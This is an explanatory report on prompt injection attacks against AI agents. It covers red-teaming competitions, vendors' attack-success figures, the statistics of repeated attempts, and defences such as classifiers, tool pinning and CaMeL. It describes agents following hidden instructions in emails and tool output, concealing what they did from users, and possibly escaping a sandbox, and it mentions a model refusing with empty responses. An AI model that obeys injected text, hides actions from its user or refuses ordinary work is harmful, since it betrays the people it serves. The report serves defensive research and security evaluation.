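Every model failed repeatedly, and in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per session, and one session could include many attempts. The success rate per attempt was therefore lower, at about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

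The gap between indirect and direct attacks was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. The models had evidently learned to resist attacks from users better than attacks in tool output. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, though, because the organisers didn't give participants identical goals for both routes.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

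The second competition dropped direct attacks and also required the agent to hide what it had done. It ran for three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a screen. The reported success rates exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round.

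Participants saw the models under random names, which differed for each person and were listed alphabetically. The first name was selected by default, so the default model was effectively random too. This prevented people from concentrating on a famous model or avoiding one with a strong reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

A participant could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. A program then checked the run for the harmful action, and a language model checked it for concealment. The language model scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria and passed it only if every score was above 7.

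Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The language-model judge never saw the attacker's text, which presumably also kept that text from influencing its verdict. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and did not test other values on this data, although a different threshold would have changed the success rates.

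In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate across all attempts, including those that participants never submitted, was about 3% overall and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among submitted attacks only, the overall rate was about 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model throughout the three-week competition. The rate should have fallen towards the end if participants had been running out of ideas, so three weeks were evidently not enough to exhaust the weaknesses of even the most resistant model. The totals therefore depend as much on when the competition stopped as on how many attacks exist.

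The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

Attacks usually transferred from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely in the other direction. For the 44 selected attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the selected attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 challenge showed a similar pattern.

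Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks on strong models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that a resistant model filters out weak attacks, so those that remain are strong against any model. Both could be true, and there is some separate evidence for a shared weakness. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several companies.

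The influence of individual participants is also a limitation, because a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, which would exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Most models ran without extended reasoning, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any separate filters, so the results describe the models rather than the products people use.

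The generous assumptions about what attackers knew probably pushed the rates up, but limits on what attackers could do pushed them down. Each attacker had a single turn and controlled one piece of text, so the Arena did not test an attacker who adjusts to the agent's replies over a long conversation.

Companies whose models took part also helped to organise the test. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, and its models performed best. The random names kept participants' preferences from affecting the results, but choices made when the scenarios were written could still have affected them. There is no sign, though, that the design favoured the companies that contributed to it. Amazon also helped with the scenarios, and the selected attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier 51% of the time.

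### Later rounds and production agents

A competition goes out of date as developers train against its results and release new models. Dziemian (2026) explained in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter, but it has held rounds more often. Reflection lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August, with scenarios about actions that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money.

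On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored the contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios came out weekly until 2 November. Reflection describes the contest as a public bug bounty on production agents, meaning that participants attacked models together with the software that companies deploy around them.

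This removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier Arena, because a successful attack now shows a problem in something closer to what customers use. It also makes results harder to interpret, because the model, a filter or a permission check might have stopped a failed attack, and a developer who wanted to reuse only the model would not know which. No results from the contest appear to be public yet.

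More capable agents also need stricter rules. A person must supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown software flaw and left its sandbox.

Finding enough skilled participants is becoming a problem. In the first Arena, in September 2024, skilled participants could usually beat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do it. The platform's chat community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep members interested. The new platform offers beginners' exercises and training certificates. If fewer skilled people take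 part, a low success rate in a future competition could mean either that the models have improved or that the best attackers have stopped coming.

### Who receives the attacks

A successful competition leaves its organisers with thousands of attacks that work on models in daily use. Defenders need these attacks for training and testing, but criminals would want them too. The Arena's organisers therefore gave different groups different parts of the data.

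They published the scenarios and the judging system so that anyone can test a model with their own attacks. They withheld nearly all the attack texts and described the most widely effective ones only in general terms. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set, but they don't receive the attacks.

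Holding some attacks back also keeps the test valid, as Dziemian points out, because a developer can't train its model on attacks it has never seen. But it means developers miss some of the attacks they most need. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, yet only Anthropic and the two institutes received them.

The public release contained 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL. Dziemian considered them safe to publish because none had transferred to a closed model, meaning one that people can use only through its developer's service. They are safe for the companies that sell closed models but less safe for people who run Qwen3 VL themselves, since its developer can't update copies that users have already downloaded. The selection also did not require that the attacks fail on other open-weight models.

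In the 2025 challenge, participants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended, which gave developers limited time to respond. Gray Swan promised not to train its own defences on the submissions, but it does use techniques from the Arena to train Shade, which it sells as a testing service. Volunteers' attacks therefore help Shade approximate a skilled human and give it an advantage over competitors that lack the data.

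Microsoft released the data from its own contest, in which participants attacked an email assistant and revised their attacks as they went. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents the dataset, which anyone, including a small company or a university group, can download without asking permission. Developers can also train models on these attacks, so a good score on the dataset may show only that a model was trained on it.

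## How is resistance measured, and what do the current figures show?

Developers usually summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases that meet a stated definition of success. The rate means little without a description of the test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that on the same 40 coding scenarios, one automated attacker succeeded against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, in 2.68% of its attempts and a stronger one in 90.93%.

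### What the percentage counts

Both of those percentages are shares of attempts. The attackers, two versions of Gray Swan's Shade, had 200 tries at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic also counts the scenarios in which at least one try worked. The weaker attacker succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or about two thirds. The share of attempts is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who sends a single email, but the scenario count is more useful if the attacker can keep trying.

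Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get before it counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. If OpenAI had counted any interaction as a failure, Astra's failure rate would have been 27% instead of zero. Requiring proof of damage lowers the rate. Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed theft of their planted secret in only about an eighth of the cases they counted as vulnerable.

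Safeguards around the model also change the figure. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The rate measured without these safeguards is the one that matters to a company building its own agent on the model, because the rate measured with them describes Anthropic's product rather than the model alone.

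An agent can also get a good score by doing very little. Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which tended to explain what it was refusing and why. Reco was testing with attacks, so Fable 5 would presumably return fewer empty responses in ordinary work, and a filter around the model may have caused some of them. Still, if a mail assistant returned nothing whenever one email contained a hidden instruction, anyone could disable it by sending such an email. An attack success rate is therefore much more informative alongside the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, both with and without an attack.

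### Why fixed tests age

InjecAgent, one of two 2024 benchmarks that shaped how researchers test agents, has about a thousand fixed cases of hostile text in tool output. It checks whether the model makes the tool call the attacker wants. It reports the attack success rate both for all cases and for only those in which the model's output was valid, because a model that garbles its tool calls would otherwise look safe.

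AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, gives agents working tools in simulated settings such as an office and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. It measures how often attacks reach their goal and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. New attacks are easy to add, but many later studies have used only the ones supplied.

A fixed list of attacks becomes less informative over time. It contains attacks that worked on the models of the time, and developers then train on those attacks or similar ones. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this training may teach a model only to recognise familiar wording. Eventually every new model scores close to 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason.

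An automated attacker can go out of date in the same way if it isn't retrained. Gray Swan trained the weaker version of Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. It trained the stronger version longer and on more diverse attacks. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios shows that the low figure for Opus 5 mostly reflected the weaker attacker's limits.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues for specialised automated attackers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks are a poor measure of how susceptible a system is. Google's own attackers optimise a hostile text, which the company then tests on many conversations the attacker has not seen. To succeed, the text must extract the user's private information whatever the conversation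 is about, which is harder than making the assistant misbehave in some general way.

SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The newer model was harder to attack, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

Gray Swan updates its benchmark with attacks from its latest competitions, so scores from different editions are not comparable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed against that model, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and its figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. OpenAI's September figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own edition of the benchmark, was 27.0%. These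 increases do not show that either model got worse, because the attacks and some of the test settings had changed.

The benchmark's attacks come from competitions, where participants tailor them to the models included. Those models therefore do worse on the benchmark than models that were not included, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions left out. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then measures how well attacks written for other models transfer. A participant working directly on one of the reported models might do considerably better.

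### What happens over many attempts

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding each time someone tries it. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would fail overall only if every attempt failed, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula was fairly close at ten attempts and much too high at 100.

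The average success rate at one attempt doesn't determine the rate after many attempts, mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attack fails in 19 of 20 scenarios and every attack succeeds in the last one, the average is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. If attacks instead succeeded 5% of the time in every scenario, the average after one attempt would also be 5%, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once in nearly all of them.

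Real results fall between these extremes. If pᵢ is the success rate in scenario i, the expected success rate after k independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios. This average cannot exceed 1 − (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, because each further increase in pᵢ raises the result by less. The gap tends to widen as success rates vary more across scenarios.

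A February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows a larger gap. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success within about 40 attempts. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them even without safeguards.

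A low average success rate can hide a weak spot. In Anthropic's September computer-use test, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 5 of 2,800 attempts (0.18%). All five successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts at that scenario.

The formula also assumes that later attempts are no better than the first. That is reasonable for attacks drawn at random from a fixed collection, but an attacker who studies each failure and revises the text may improve, and the formula will then underestimate their chance of success.

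### Anthropic's results by surface

Developers use "surface" to mean the kind of environment an agent works in. Anthropic covers four: coding, tool use, computer use (operating a screen) and browsing. The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1 and its contemporaries. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that model's system card, which also has a section on prompt injection.

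Gray Swan's benchmark covers every surface except browsing, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, and those for Fable 5 were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

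The most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their ordinary blocking classifiers but without the prompt injection probes. It tested the publicly available versions of other companies' models, which may or may not include extra safeguards. This difference would, if anything, have favored the other companies' models.

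The rate for Fable 5.1 is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if every run had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The result is good evidence that known attacks rarely work on the model, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between similarly low rates.

Anthropic's other tests are less reassuring about coding. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, without and then with added safeguards. These safeguards are prompt injection probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the browser test. All the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting. Each row is a separate test, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

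| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, weaker Shade attacker | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 2.68%, then 0.39% | 0.3%, then 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 90.93%, then 18.21% | 19.47%, then 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 0.18%, then 0.18% | 2.25%, then 1.46% |
| Browser, attacks from professional testers | 2.64%, then 0% | 2.09%, then 0% | 0.28%, then 0% |

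The probes made a large difference in coding for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but they did not stop a persistent attacker. With probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. In computer use, the probes did not change the attack success rate for either model, although even without them there were only two successes against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5.

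Most of the responses behind Fable 5.1's coding figures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because requests that Anthropic's classifiers flag as possible hacking are routed to it. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the test with the weaker attacker, and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. Every successful attack in both tests succeeded against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests and resisted the attack in all of them.

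That record is impressive, but it may exaggerate how resistant Fable 5.1 is. The classifiers presumably divert requests in which the task or the injected text looks most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones. Shade's earlier training against older Claude models could also have made it better at attacking Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1. The combined figure is more relevant to customers, because the handover applies to them too. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact.

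The same handover explains most of the successful browser attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, but 20 of those successes were against Opus 4.8, which handled only about 11% of the attempts. Opus 4.8 failed in roughly one in six of the attempts it received. In an earlier set of browser figures from Anthropic, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

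The zeros in the table's last row may overstate resistance to attack. Anthropic's testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on the newer models, so nobody had revised them to get past auto mode. The test also had only 110 environments, and zero failures in 110 independent environments would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to nearly 3% of environments. The condition without safeguards, however, is harsher than what customers experience in Claude Cowork, the product used for the test, where the probes are always on.

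Small details of a test can also affect its results, so a model's published rate applies only to the settings the tester used. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default in Anthropic's interface had changed. In the corrected results, thinking made Opus 5 more resistant in computer use, lowering the attack success rate from 3.57% to 0.18%. Against the stronger coding attacker, Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking.

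### OpenAI's and Google's results

Gray Swan also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year. With OpenAI's safeguards on, attackers had an estimated average chance of 8.5% across scenarios of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

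This 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Both figures come from Gray Swan, and both tests allowed 15 attempts, but they used different sets of attacks and different safeguards. OpenAI's result does show that Astra is much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra with Claude would require testing both models against the same attacks under matching conditions.

OpenAI's internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model. The failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports slightly lower failure rates than Sol's for two sister models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. It also notes that these figures are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

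Direct attacks now rarely succeed in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of them and Astra on about 0.01%. OpenAI regards the test as saturated, which means it can no longer measure much improvement.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra's internal score mainly shows how well it resists a kind of attacker it was trained against. For its fixed jailbreaking tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for the prompt injection tests, so Gray Swan's benchmark is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

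Anthropic's comparison includes Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash but not the newer Gemini 4. The security vendor PromptArmor has tested Gemini 4 Carbon on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark to have produced successful attacks on that model. This could mean that Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant, or that few others have tested it. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to present its attacks as the strongest available. Even so, a single verified success is enough to show that the model is not immune.

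### What developers leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection rates without reporting alongside them how often the agent finished the user's task. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but its prompt injection results include no figure for this. Anthropic doesn't report how often its probes raise a false alarm on harmless tool results. A method for measuring task completion exists, since AgentDojo did so in 2024. A customer choosing between two safeguards needs to know how much each one reduces task completion.

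OpenAI reports less detail than Anthropic in several other respects. It combines coding, tool use and computer use into one average, although resistance can differ widely between them, as the results for Fable 5.1 show. It gives Astra's result on Gray Swan's benchmark only with safeguards on, so a developer can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the model. For its internal test, it reports an average per attempt but no figure for repeated attempts. OpenAI publishes results for repeated jailbreak attempts, and similar results for prompt injection would be useful.

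Anthropic reports results separately for each surface, many of them both with and without its probes. However, it uses attackers that refine their texts automatically only for coding and computer use. Its 0.0% figure for tool use, the surface closest to the mail assistant, comes entirely from a fixed set of attacks. That figure deserves less confidence than the coding figures, because the stronger version of Shade worsened the coding results.

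Both companies concentrate on hostile text in the material an agent reads while it works. Neither gives a separate rate for instructions in tool descriptions, where Shaikh and Montaruli found large differences between models. Neither gives any rate for injected text that enters an agent's memory and takes effect in a later session. A developer whose agent connects to MCP servers from unknown publishers, or keeps notes between sessions, would have to test for these attacks separately.

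Neither company's figures make clear how often the user would have noticed a successful attack, either. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the model follows an injected instruction, whether the agent mentions the attack in its final answer or the attack leaves no visible sign. It judges severity only for the browser test, where a manual check found that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

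### What a low rate means at high volume

The number of successful attacks on an agent depends on how many hostile items it reads as well as on how well it resists them. An agent that reads 5,000 items a day and follows 0.1% of injected instructions would average five successful attacks a day only if every item contained an attack.

An agent may meet very few injections on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight pages in a million, and most were harmless. An agent that read 5,000 random pages a day would meet one about every 25 days. If it followed one in a thousand of these injections, it would follow its first after more than 60 years on average. This estimate is optimistic because the search could find only known phrases and because agents don't visit pages at random.

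Email is different because the sender chooses the target. If 1% of the 5,000 items were hostile, the agent would face 50 attacks a day and follow one about every 20 days. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts with the same success rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But many failed attempts might attract attention, so a careful attacker would not want to make that many against one person.

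An attacker could instead send the same message to many people. In Anthropic's example, one email goes to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker could expect one success on average, but the results would probably not be independent, since many of the recipients would be using the same model with similar tools. The same email may therefore fail on nearly all the assistants or work on hundreds of them. An average success rate doesn't show whether losses will be small and frequent or large and rare.

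The attacker's preparation matters more than any of these calculations. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. That is true of someone emailing a stranger's private assistant, but less true for coding agents, since anyone can subscribe to the same product, copy a public repository and practise in private. The victim's agent would then receive only the version that worked, and the failed attempts would appear only in the attacker's logs.

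## Which defences hold up, and can the problem be solved?

Because attackers can test attacks in private, a defence has to hold against someone who has already studied it. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, add classifiers that flag suspect text, or check tool definitions and monitor them for changes. They can also design the agent so that following an injected instruction does little harm. Training and classifiers require the least change to an existing agent, but both depend on a model judging hostile text correctly.

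### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers train a model to rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool output, using conversations in which these sources conflict. This training makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked text. It adds nothing to the cost of running the agent, and it is probably the main reason known attacks now rarely succeed against the best models.

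Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it worse at related judgements. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained by one such method, SecAlign. Each model played an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. When an email claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, the original model replied 54% of the time and the SecAlign version 88%. Without that claim, the rates were 50% and 85%.

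The researchers also gave both versions of the model about 4,300 human-written injections and asked them to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither version sent an email, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. These results cover one model and one training method, so they don't show that all such training reduces warnings.

A simpler option is to put the warning in the agent's prompt. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that carry out long tasks by running shell commands. Adding a few lines of instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. That is a large improvement, but about one attack in seven still succeeded, and the effect on the agents' ordinary work varied from model to model.

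### Classifiers that flag suspect text

A classifier is a separate model, usually small, that reads text before the agent acts on it and scores how much the text resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software can remove the text, block the next tool call or warn the user. Anthropic's probes are classifiers, and they made coding attacks much less successful against two of its models.

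Lowering a classifier's detection threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary email. Classifiers built for one setting may do badly in another. When Nguyen and colleagues added classifiers designed for chat to their shell agents, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on a set of cases chosen for their high attack success rates.

Some hostile emails don't look like attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two releases of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta built Prompt Guard to detect typical injection wording, which these emails lacked. A classifier that processes only the email also has no information about what the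 user has authorised.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Ten of the defences addressed prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

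AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. For two methods that change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also beat three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

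People did even better than the automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the classifier's scores. This setup tested whether each defence could fail, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The defences also can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. They still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

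Later work has found the same weakness in newer models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each response before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

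A filter that blocks known secrets solves an easier problem than most defences for agents, because the developer knows in advance what must not get out. But it couldn't detect whether a call to mark an email as read came from the user's request or from instructions in a newsletter.

### Pinning and checking tool definitions

When a user approves a tool, the host can store a fingerprint of its definition and check later definitions from the server against it. If they don't match, the host blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. Security engineers call this pinning. It directly counters rug pulls, and because the comparison is exact, an attacker can't get around it with persuasive wording.

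Pinning creates work whenever a publisher makes a legitimate change, and users who approve every update without reading it gain little from it. It also doesn't help if the definition was already malicious when the user first approved it. Nor does it detect changes outside the definition, so a publisher could still alter the program behind it or the results that program returns.

Somebody therefore has to check the definition before the first approval. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner rejected fewer than half of their attack scenarios. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* proposes comparing the description with the tool's source code. A language model first summarises what the code does, without access to the description. It then checks the description for anything the code doesn't support, such as an instruction in a calculator's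 description to read private files.

In a test on 503 tools, the best model classified 93.8% correctly. It missed 16 of the 377 poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged 15 of the 126 harmless ones. In 14 of those 15 cases, the benchmark's code was a simplified stand-in that did less than its description stated, so real tools might cause fewer false alarms. Methods that used only the description did much worse. One missed 61% of the poisoned tools, and another caught them all but flagged 91% of the harmless ones.

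The method needs the source code, which is unavailable for many remote MCP servers. Its results also depended heavily on the model, with the weakest classifying only 23% of tools correctly. The researchers assumed that the code was not deceptive and did not test attackers who try to mislead the checker. They leave automatic rechecking of changed tools to future work, although that is where checking and pinning would complement each other best.

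### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An agent can also plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model has tools and receives the user's request but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, so it can have a summary shown to the user without reading it.

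*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in this pattern and built CaMeL to close it. Suppose the user wants to send a document to an address mentioned in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes could make it return a different one. The agent would then follow its planned steps exactly but send the document to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go.

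In the mailbox run, the user asks which of today's emails are urgent, and a shop's newsletter contains an instruction to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary. Under CaMeL, the privileged model begins by writing a short program. It works from the user's request and the tool definitions, and no email has yet entered its context window. In simplified form, the program might be:

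```python
messages = search_mail(since="today", unread_only=True)
for message in messages:
    urgent = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Does this need action today?", message, answer="yes or no")
    if urgent == "yes":
        show_user(message)
```

The program contains no call that marks a message as read, because the user didn't ask for that. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the five messages as "messages". It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it.

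Next, the interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model one at a time. The newsletter may fool this model completely, but the model has no tool for marking messages as read and can only answer yes or no about the newsletter itself. At worst, an advertisement appears among the urgent messages. The interpreter sends the client's email in a separate call that the newsletter can't influence, so the user still learns about the four o'clock deadline.

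The protection would be weaker if the privileged model instead wrote a program that passed all five messages to the quarantined model in one call and asked for a summary. An instruction in the newsletter could then still make the quarantined model leave the client out of the summary. No rule would prevent this, because the user is allowed to read the summary. The client's message would at least remain unread in the inbox.

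CaMeL's rules on data matter when an action uses something from an email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a reminder to the address given in a client's message. The interpreter tags the address, and anything the program derives from it, as coming from an untrusted source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy for sending email might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

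No model makes that decision, so its reliability doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment of a similar email example, in which injected text can't change the subject or body of the outgoing message. The injected text can affect the recipient's address, but the address keeps an "untrusted" label that a policy can check.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves uncovered

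CaMeL performed well in its original evaluation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple prompts or filters.

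Other benchmarks show a larger drop in task completion. The privileged model has to write code for tool results it has never seen, so it needs to know their format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added this information to every tool description and tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL still reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models become better at planning.

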